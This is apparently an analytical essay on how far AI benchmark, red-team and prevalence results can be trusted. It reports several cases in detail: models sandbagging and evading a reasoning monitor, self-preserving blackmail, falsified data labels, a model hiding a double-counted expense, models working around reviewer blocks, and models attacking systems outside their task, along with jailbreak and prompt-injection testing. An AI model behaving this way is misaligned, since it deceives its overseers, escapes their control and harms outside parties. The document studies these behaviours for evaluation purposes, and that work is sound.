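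Lee and Brumley's main figures are best-of-three results. By that measure, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of 41 bugs, or 44%. It typically succeeded in two of three runs on those bugs, so its rate per run was probably closer to 30%. Cheng and colleagues combine the arms with and without coaching, which makes six runs per bug, and report 21 of 41, or 51%. Much of the difference between that 51% and the 24% for Opus 5 comes from how successes were counted, so the two figures don't show that Mythos Preview, the older model, was twice as good.

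Reporting the best run makes sense when the question is about danger, because an attacker can run a model many times in private, throw away the failures and use the one exploit that works. Lee and Brumley say they want to find the ceiling of what a model can do, and they publish the agreement between runs separately. A business that wants to give the model a job once and rely on the result needs the average instead. A best-of-three score supports the claim that the model can do the task within three attempts, but not that it usually does.

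All of this works only if the reader knows how many attempts there were. Kearns cites research on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, which found that selective reporting of results from commercial models had distorted the comparisons. If a company tests several versions and publishes only the best, the winner's score includes some luck. The amount grows with the number of versions tested, and no formula can remove it unless the company publishes that number.

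## Can a benchmark show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model can't do something dangerous, which is harder than showing that it can. A model that writes one working exploit can write exploits, at least sometimes. If it writes none, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have picked the wrong task or stopped too early, or the model may not have tried.

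Some tests are designed to exclude those other explanations. A rule-out evaluation is a task that any model with the dangerous capability should be able to do, so failure is evidence that the model lacks it. Anthropic used a suite of automated AI research tasks this way. It wanted to know whether a model could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up their work, which no short test can measure. So it gave models smaller jobs, such as speeding up the training of a language model or writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). A model that failed these probably couldn't do the larger job either.

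### The argument in steps

1. A model with the dangerous capability could do this task.
2. The testers got the model's best performance out of it.
3. The model tried to succeed.
4. The model failed.
5. Therefore, the model lacks the dangerous capability.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but usually they are only likely. Suppose the testers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability. Let a be the chance that a capable model fails the test anyway, and b the chance that an incapable one fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is capable even though it failed is

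0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

If we start with a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, how much a failed test lowers that chance depends on how often models with and without the capability fail. If models with it fail 5% of the time and models without it fail 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 1%. If careless testing raises the 5% to 40%, a failure lowers the chance only to 10%. These figures are invented, but most disputes about tests meant to rule out a capability are about how often a model that has it would fail.

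Passing a test for a dangerous capability doesn't prove that a model has that capability. Anthropic describes its biological design tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so a model can pass them and still lack other skills the dangerous work requires.

### Does the dangerous work depend on the task?

Choosing a benchmark task requires guessing what the dangerous work would involve. Most AI researchers never write a compiler, for example, so a model that is bad at writing them could still speed up AI research a good deal.

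Failing an easy task is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because any model with that capability would surely pass. But weaker models soon pass the task too, and then it can no longer help rule the capability out. A hard task stays useful for longer, but failing it is weaker evidence, since a model might be dangerous without being good enough to pass.

OpenAI faces this choice with its Critical threshold for biology. In one of its four current tests, a model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than open-ended design, so it treats a low score as a possible sign that a model can't do open-ended design either. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.60. OpenAI based that mark on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says it was difficult to set, so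 how much Astra's failure shows depends on how well they judged where danger begins.

### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance from a model. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on a model's capability, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools might reveal more.

Astra's hacking results show how much this can matter. Irregular, a security company, gave the model 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with web access and up to 64 helper agents but no hints. Astra broke the hardened operating system within 12 hours. The browser took 29 hours, plus another 12 to adapt the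 attack to the official release, so it would have counted as a failure under a one-day limit. The two sets of targets may differ in difficulty, but it would have been wrong to conclude from Irregular's results that Astra couldn't break hardened targets.

Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi uses this point to criticize the company's own evidence. Anthropic used a protein-design project to rank Opus 5 below Mythos 5, but one of Opus 5's attempts produced nothing for its last eight hours. He argues that a smart user wouldn't let that happen, and that what matters is how much such a user can get out of the model. He's right that unattended runs don't show the model's limit, but they do show that Opus 5 needs supervision, which is relevant if the worry is that it could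 replace a scarce expert.

A score can be so low that it casts doubt on the test. OpenAI used to ask models which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did, though the models weren't told this, so a model that picked one at random would be right about 20% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero. Astra's zero probably reflects how it answered, perhaps by naming several candidates, more than what it knew. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some early versions of the model worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a software setting.

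### Refusals that look like failures

Safety training can lower a model's score on a dangerous topic without removing the knowledge. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's pass mark of 80%. That works out to 38 correct answers, but the model refused or only partly answered another 16 questions. OpenAI counts those 16 as successes to get an upper bound, which raises the score to 90%. Excluding them gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the pass mark.

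The adjustment can make a more cautious model look more capable. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores to this effect, and OpenAI also attributes them mostly to safety training. Testing a helpful-only version, as both companies do for some of their biology tests, is a better solution because a model that doesn't refuse needs no adjustment.

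### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. At a lower setting the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and the testing lasted only three days.

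Opus 5 mentions tests less often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that this decline isn't reassuring, because Opus 5 can usually tell tests from real use but rarely mentions it. In the institute's main evaluation, Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs. When shown pairs of transcripts and asked which came from real use, it was right 95% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.7. The institute doesn't know how much unmentioned recognition affects models' behavior, though it cites some evidence that it can.

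Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was aware of being evaluated but didn't say so, using a tool that translates its internal activity into short phrases. In one task, an early snapshot of Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that it might count a receipt twice. Neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader, but the tool's output included "the grader likely won't care". The model then reported the double-counted total without a warning. These translations can be wrong, so a single example is suggestive at best.

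### Deliberate underperformance

Recognising a test does not in itself give a model a reason to do badly on it. A capability score becomes misleading if the model also deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without getting caught. It gave the model 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and told it to underperform. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by the same amount. Another model then read their written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model, even when they weren't trying to hide. OpenAI concludes that if Astra did sandbag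 covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

A drop of 16 points could easily push a model below a pass mark. But Astra underperformed when instructed to, and OpenAI stresses in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The company has seen no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which should limit concealment to tasks that need little written reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall.

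The alignment argument is the weakest of these, because it relies on tests that Astra may also recognise. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, argues on these grounds that Astra might be faking its good behaviour. OpenAI checked for this in a simulation of its employees' coding work by excluding every task in which either model mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. However, this check would not exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

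Anthropic checked for sandbagging by sampling 850 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Opus 5. An automated grader flagged 18 as at least slightly suspicious, and in 16 of those the model had noticed a way to get extra points but rejected it as cheating. Anthropic found no sandbagging that would have affected the results, and monitoring during training and internal use found none either. This is decent evidence against clumsy sandbagging, but it gives little assurance about a model that keeps its intentions out of its reasoning, as Astra could when told to.

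The suspicion has become more specific with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed even more evaluation awareness. Its scores on OpenAI's High-level biology tests fell slightly from the previous model's, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi thinks the most likely explanation is that the model recognized that OpenAI was testing it and held back. But different tests can easily give different results, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. His explanation is a guess, though OpenAI's own results suggest the company would struggle to disprove it.

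No disclosure offers good evidence that a model has deliberately underperformed on dangerous-capability tests, but the available checks would probably miss such underperformance. This uncertainty affects low scores almost exclusively, because a model can't score well on a sound test without the ability being tested. Astra's hacking results are valid whether or not it held back, but treating its low scores on the Critical biology tests as evidence of inability requires assuming that it didn't.

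### When the models pass

Anthropic's AI research suite failed as a rule-out test because the models became too capable. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or, in this case, rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic sets each pass mark according to how many hours of human work the result would represent.

| Task | Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Pass mark | Human work it represents |
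|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, a small program for one calculation | 449 times faster | 300 times | 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training | 69 times faster | 4 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| The same, starting from optimised code | 14 times faster | 4 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot | 31.3 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Forecasting (error, so lower is better) | 5.68 | 5.3 | 40 hours |
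| Writing a compiler | 81% of complex tests | 90% | 40 hours |

Opus 5 passes all but two tasks in the full suite, and Anthropic no longer relies on the suite to show that a model is below the threshold. The passes don't show that Opus 5 is above the threshold either, because even the hardest task is a week's work for one person, which is far less than replacing a research staff.

The two misses in the table aren't enough to support the argument. Opus 5 missed the forecasting mark, but Mythos 5 and the older, weaker Opus 4.7 both passed it. Opus 5 is unlikely to lack a skill that Opus 4.7 had, so chance or the test set-up is a better explanation. The compiler result is stronger evidence of a missing skill, but it isn't clear that the threshold depends on skill with compilers.

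Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically speed up progress, which Anthropic currently takes to mean a sustained doubling of its pace. Without the suite, the company relies on its staff's experience, the trend in model capabilities and internal measures of productivity.

In its case for Opus 5, Anthropic gives the most weight to staff experience. Employees used the model heavily before release, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This evidence comes from real work, including the long and vague parts that tests leave out. It can rule out the extreme case, because a research staff would surely notice a model that could do everyone's job, but it would be much less reliable for a model that came close. Anthropic reports no survey or count of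 failures, and the employees judging the model work for the company that wants to release it.

The capability trend comes from Anthropic's combined benchmark index. Opus 5 is the first Opus model to score above the trend line fitted to models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic sees no acceleration beyond the one that began with Mythos Preview, but calls the evidence inconclusive. The index can show that models are improving faster, but not that AI is the cause, since more computing power would have the same effect. It also lags, because faster research affects the index only after it produces a new model.

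The productivity measures are the most directly relevant to the threshold. They combine estimates of time saved with data on how much staff use AI and how much work it contributes to. Anthropic says they show a meaningful speed-up, though less than a doubling, with more of it in engineering than in research judgement. They show no jump when Opus 5 arrived, but staff may need longer than a pre-release period to change how they work. Anthropic keeps most of these figures private for competitive reasons, so outsiders must rely on its account of the most relevant evidence.

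thezvi complains that Anthropic is now "going on vibes". That's a little harsh, since a private measurement is still a measurement. But a reader can check a failed test against a published pass mark, and nothing in the new evidence allows that.

OpenAI also replaced its older tests of AI self-improvement, because one was close to saturation and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. One of the new tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, below the mark for High, and OpenAI placed the model below that threshold in September. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold by November, so even a good new suite may rule out a capability for only one or two models.

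### A high score and its effect in the world

A high score shows that a model has some ability, but not how much harm people could do with it. The questions in SecureBio's virology test are about problems in laboratory experiments, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The 36 experts who took the test averaged 22.1%, while Opus 4.8 scored 47% and Opus 5 scored 59%.

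Hong and colleagues (2026) measured what people could do with such help in a randomised trial of 153 participants, using models from mid-2025. They found that the models gave laboratory novices no significant help on the main endpoint, the outcome that decides whether a trial has found an effect.

These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. In the virology test, the model gets a clear description of a problem, written by an expert. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, judge whether the answer is any good and then carry it out by hand. A model could know far more than the experts and still be little help to someone who gets stuck on these steps. The trial is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of real-world danger, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

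A finding of "no significant help" also doesn't mean that the models gave no help. Suppose 10% of novices would succeed without a model. A trial of this size, split into two equal groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raised that figure to about 27%. If the model raised it to 15%, the trial would miss the effect more than 80% of the time. The trial used models about a year older than Opus 5, and newer models may help more.

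OpenAI suspects that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things holding novices back, so its tests for the High threshold focus on troubleshooting. Only a trial with people can show whether a model's answers make up for the missing skill. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and says further laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

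## What does a red-team finding establish?

Red teaming is the search for a model's failures, and a single success shows that a failure is possible. But the testers may have worked hard to produce it, so outsiders learn little about how the model behaves when nobody is trying to break it. Benchmarks have the opposite problem, because a model may fail one simply because the testers didn't get its best performance out of it.

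### Who searches, and when they stop

Developers combine several kinds of red-teaming. Anthropic tests its safeguards in-house, pays crowd workers to attack its models, brings in outside experts and runs a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses. OpenAI also makes heavy use of AI models that it instructs to attack other models. These can make thousands of attempts, far more than a virologist could, but a virologist can tell whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon.

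Testers can attack either the bare model or the protected product. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers used in production, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. These tests therefore measure only one layer of protection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off. Like benchmark scores, results from such tests don't show what an ordinary user would encounter.

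Red-team testers stop when they succeed or run out of time or attempts, so their results depend on those limits. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 prompt-injection attacks from its own collection. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt against Astra had the same chance of working, the chance per attempt would be about 0.6%, which sounds much safer but describes the same resistance.

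Sometimes the most useful red-team result is how long testers took to get past a model's safeguards. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, every system the AI Security Institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This increase showed that the safeguards had improved, even though testers could still break them.

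### What a single failure proves

One counterexample refutes the claim that a model never does something. If testers can reproduce a failure, the snapshot they tested can fail that way under the same conditions, however many benchmarks it has passed.

A red-team finding doesn't show how often a failure occurs in ordinary use, because the testers chose the situation. Estimating that rate requires a sample of ordinary use. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model with a browsing task comes across a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples. But OpenAI designed the test to produce this behaviour and revised it repeatedly, so the 52% partly reflects the designers' skill at eliciting it.

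A failure in one model doesn't show that other models share it, or that the same model would fail elsewhere. Showing either requires more tests, or an argument that the models or settings share the cause. AISI has some evidence across models about cheating, which it defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its hacking evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating on hard hacking tasks is therefore not limited to one company's models. These results don't show whether the same models cheat on other kinds of tasks, such as bookkeeping.

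Sometimes a reported failure isn't one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study of models that cheated at chess against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain innocently. But the study's researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, when it might also just have been playing badly.

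### What testers need to report

Readers can't tell how far a finding extends unless the testers describe how they got it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes the model trying to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model pretended to be a blind person. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website because the model couldn't browse the web. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the testers encouraged the model to lie. The story shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but it's poor evidence that the model could plan and carry out such a scheme alone.

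Even careful testers can make mistakes in setting up a test. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including a configuration mistake that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The safeguards were off, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. The result still shows considerable skill, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But an official at the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

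Red-teamers can miss a rare failure if they make too few attempts. Apollo Research put Astra in a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Testers should also report how often the failure recurs when they repeat the attempt. Summerfield and colleagues compare a single observation to seeing a tennis player call a good serve out. The player may be a cheat or may have misjudged one ball, and an observer can tell which only by watching more calls.

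Red-team reports should also give separate rates for failures of different severity. OpenAI tested what models do after an automated reviewer blocks one of their actions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying something similar. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in the reviewer's configuration, which is much more worrying. The 5% figure alone would not have shown this difference.

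Finally, testers should report which safeguards were on, what the developer changed afterwards and whether the attack still works. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. Rerunning the old jailbreaks checks the known repairs, and new attacks can reveal weaknesses those repairs missed.

### The blackmail scenario

One of the best-known red-team findings comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. The testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails described the new system as more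 capable but sharing the model's values, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. It reported that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The finding refutes any claim that Claude Opus 4 would never blackmail someone. The 84% rate measures how often the model chose blackmail in this scenario and can't be used to estimate how often office assistants would.

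A month later, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested a similar scenario on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These results made it much harder to attribute the blackmail to something peculiar to Anthropic's training.

The study by Lynch and colleagues gave evidence that the finding generalises across models, but much less that it generalises across situations. If a scenario leaves only one way to reach a goal, many models may take it for that reason, so their agreement partly reflects the scenario's design. The rate for Claude Opus 4 also differed by 12 percentage points between the system card's version of the scenario and the study's, which suggests that the scenario's details affect the result. Lynch and colleagues said they had seen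 no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

### Do people read too much into contrived scenarios?

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its makers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and stories like this convinced many researchers that apes could learn language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

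They accept that models may scheme, now or in the future, but object that a striking transcript can't show how often a behaviour occurs or what causes it. In the blackmail study, they note, the researchers acknowledge in the supplementary material that the scenario closed off other options and put the model under strong pressure. The study shows that models can produce blackmail, but provides relatively little evidence of their tendency to do so in less contrived conditions.

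They also want control conditions, meaning comparison runs that differ in one respect. In some studies, researchers tell a model to complete its tasks at all costs and also to shut itself down. If it sometimes keeps working, the result sounds like resistance to human control. But a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might be just as inconsistent, and nobody would call that an existential risk. Comparing the shutdown test with a harmless version would show how much of the behaviour comes from contradictory instructions.

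Apollo's data-labelling test shows how useful a control can be. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, whereas Apollo would have expected about 34 cases at the original rate. The explanation removed the falsification in this task, whatever its cause.

Another objection is that a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he behaves at home. Lynch and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the model had only been acting, we would expect something closer to the reverse. However, this wasn't a controlled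 comparison, because the model's own stated belief determined which group each run fell into, and that belief may not have driven its behaviour.

People usually answer this critique by saying that a severe failure needs repair however rarely it happens. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes are useful for pointing out worst cases. But they argue that the size of a danger shouldn't lower the standard of evidence for its existence, because a lower standard encourages researchers to see what they fear.

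I think both sides can be right, because deciding what to believe and deciding what to do are different problems.

 A developer should make a repair if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the failure will happen in use, H is the harm it would do and C is the cost of the repair. If the harm would be $100 million and the repair costs $100,000, the repair is worth making at any chance above 0.1%. Nobody has to believe that the failure is likely. But repairs can compete for the same staff, or make a model refuse harmless requests, and then the developer needs at least a rough idea of p. An anecdote can't provide one.

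### When Astra attacked targets outside its task

AISI's September 2026 simulation avoids some of these problems because it started from real events. In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The prompt named the permitted targets and several forbidden ones, but OpenAI says the prompt didn't specify how the agents could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

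For the new test, AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models generated the results of every action, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI then checked whether Astra would attack software outside the exercise.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports results that AISI published on 28 September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The classifiers meant to block such activity were off.

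OpenAI's system card, published 25 days earlier, gives a lower figure for Astra of 60 out of 499 samples, or 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test. Either figure shows that the behaviour can happen, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat 29.2% as a fixed property of the model.

The card also reports that the 60 attacks came from a version whose instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 out of 500. Most of the attacks in the first version therefore depended on ambiguous instructions, which a single transcript couldn't have shown. The two remaining attacks show that clearer instructions don't fully prevent the behaviour.

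Astra often asked for permission, which neither older model ever did. But the requests alone are not reassuring, because it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even in some cases where it had identified the reply as automated in its reasoning.

The main doubt is whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do. A model that attacks whenever it thinks its surroundings are simulated is therefore still dangerous if it's sometimes wrong, because it could attack a real system by mistake.

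The finding supports the claim that, in this simulation, Astra with its classifiers off can attack targets outside its task and does so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't show that the protected product would complete such an attack, or that Astra is generally worse than Sol at staying within its permissions.

### Why one repair doesn't fix the whole class

OpenAI's own tests mostly rank the two models in the opposite order. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July, OpenAI placed forbidden targets near some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. Sol made a substantial attack on those targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The table shows this result alongside three other tests of whether a model respects limits, all run without the full production safeguards.

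| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automated reviewer's refusal (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Works around warnings or access errors in office tasks (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target during a hard hacking problem (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completes an attack on outside software in a simulated exercise (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra's zero on the planted-target test is some evidence that its training carried over to a new situation. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but says it didn't build training exercises to match that test. AISI's result shows that the training didn't carry over to every situation, so the zero doesn't establish that OpenAI fixed the tendency behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also warns that its test covers only two planted services and can't establish that Astra would respect every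 boundary.

People apply a label such as "goes beyond its permissions" to many different situations. Training a model on examples of that failure changes how it responds to those examples and to situations it treats as similar, which may not match the ones the label covers. The developer therefore has to test which other situations the fix works in.

One way to test whether a repair is general is to attack the model with an automated attacker that wasn't used to generate its training data. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from such an attacker. OpenAI also used held-out attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. Tests with held-out attackers are better evidence of a general repair than rerunning old attacks, but they still cover only the kinds of attack that those attackers can find.

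A repair can also hide a failure instead of removing it. Summerfield and colleagues cite research in which developers monitored models' written reasoning to prevent cheating, and the models apparently learned to keep their intentions out of that reasoning. If a retest relies on the same monitor, fewer detected failures could mean that the model misbehaves less or is harder to catch, so testers also need to check the model's actions.

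When testers confirm a repair, their finding applies only to the snapshot they retested. In September, Astra was OpenAI's most robust frontier model against jailbreaks, but by November its successor was less resistant to them.

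## How often will a behaviour found in testing occur in use?

The prevalence of a behaviour is how often it occurs in a stated population of uses. A red-team finding can't supply this number. Estimating it requires a defined population of uses, a representative sample, and a detector with known error rates.

### Population, sample and detector

The population needs a unit, because the same behaviour can have very different rates per response and per task. Suppose a coding agent misbehaves in 0.01% of its responses and writes 200 responses in a long task. If the failures are spread evenly, about 2% of such tasks will contain at least one.

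Using real conversations doesn't guarantee a representative sample. OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" from users' conversations, but it picks cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit has a similar problem because it starts from about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

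The detector is usually another AI model, since nobody can read a million transcripts. If π is the true prevalence, s the share of failures that the detector catches and f the share of harmless uses that it wrongly flags, the share of uses it flags is

q = sπ + f(1 − π)

which rearranges to

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

When failures are rare, even a very low false-positive rate can make the estimated failure rate far too high. Suppose 100 uses in a million are failures, and the detector catches 80% of failures but also flags 0.1% of harmless uses. It will flag 80 real failures and about 1,000 harmless uses, so the raw rate will be about eleven times the true rate. People can reread the 1,080 flagged cases and remove the false alarms, but they won't reread the other 998,920 to find the 20 failures that the detector missed, so the corrected rate tends to be too low.

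### When a random sample contains no failures

A test that finds no failures still leaves room for some. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

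If a test produces no failures in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. But a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but testers can't tell from this result. To lower the bound to one in a million, they would need three million trials without a failure.

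The rule works well for the 20,000 clean runs in Apollo Research's data-labelling test of GPT-6 Astra. It gives an upper bound of 0.015% for that task when the prompt explains the harm, but the test provides no bound for other tasks.

Missed detections raise the upper bound on prevalence. A detector that catches a share s of failures flags them at a rate of sπ, so the bound becomes 3/(ns). If it catches half of them, a clean result in 1,000 trials is consistent with a prevalence of up to 0.6%. If it catches 11%, a larger share than OpenAI's monitor caught when Astra was told to underperform covertly, the bound rises to 2.7%.

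### When red-teamers find nothing

The rule of three doesn't apply to red teaming, because the attempts are neither random nor independent.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against prompt injections in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards on. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.23% if applied to the 1,290 attempts and 2.3% if applied to the 129 scenarios, but neither figure is a valid bound on how often attacks will succeed in use.

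Another test in the same card shows that attempts can be far from independent. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 was operating a computer. Without extra safeguards and with the model's extended thinking on, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of them were in one scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% there and zero in the other 13. If Anthropic had left out that scenario, all 2,600 remaining attempts would have failed, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of only 0.12%.

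The choice of test attempts can make the measured success rate too high or too low. Anthropic selected browser scenarios in which the model always sees the attack. Most web pages don't contain one, so attacks should succeed less often in ordinary browsing. But a real attacker may think of something the testers didn't try. Once a method works, the attacker can reuse and share it, so the success rate could go from zero to very high within a day.

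Suppose a system card states that testers found no critical-severity jailbreak. This supports the claim that these testers, with the time and access they had, found nothing the developer graded as critical. They may have found several jailbreaks the developer graded as less severe. The statement doesn't imply that critical-severity jailbreaks are rare, let alone that none exist.

A null result is more informative if the same attacks work on a less protected target. Anthropic's browser attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when Opus 5 ran with thinking but without the extra safeguards. Because the attacks could succeed against the model without them, their failure against the full set-up is decent evidence that the safeguards stop attacks of this kind. If the attacks had failed in both conditions, readers couldn't tell whether the safeguards helped.

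### Ten runs out of 122

In AISI's July hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. (This uses Wilson's formula, which suits small counts better than the usual standard error.)

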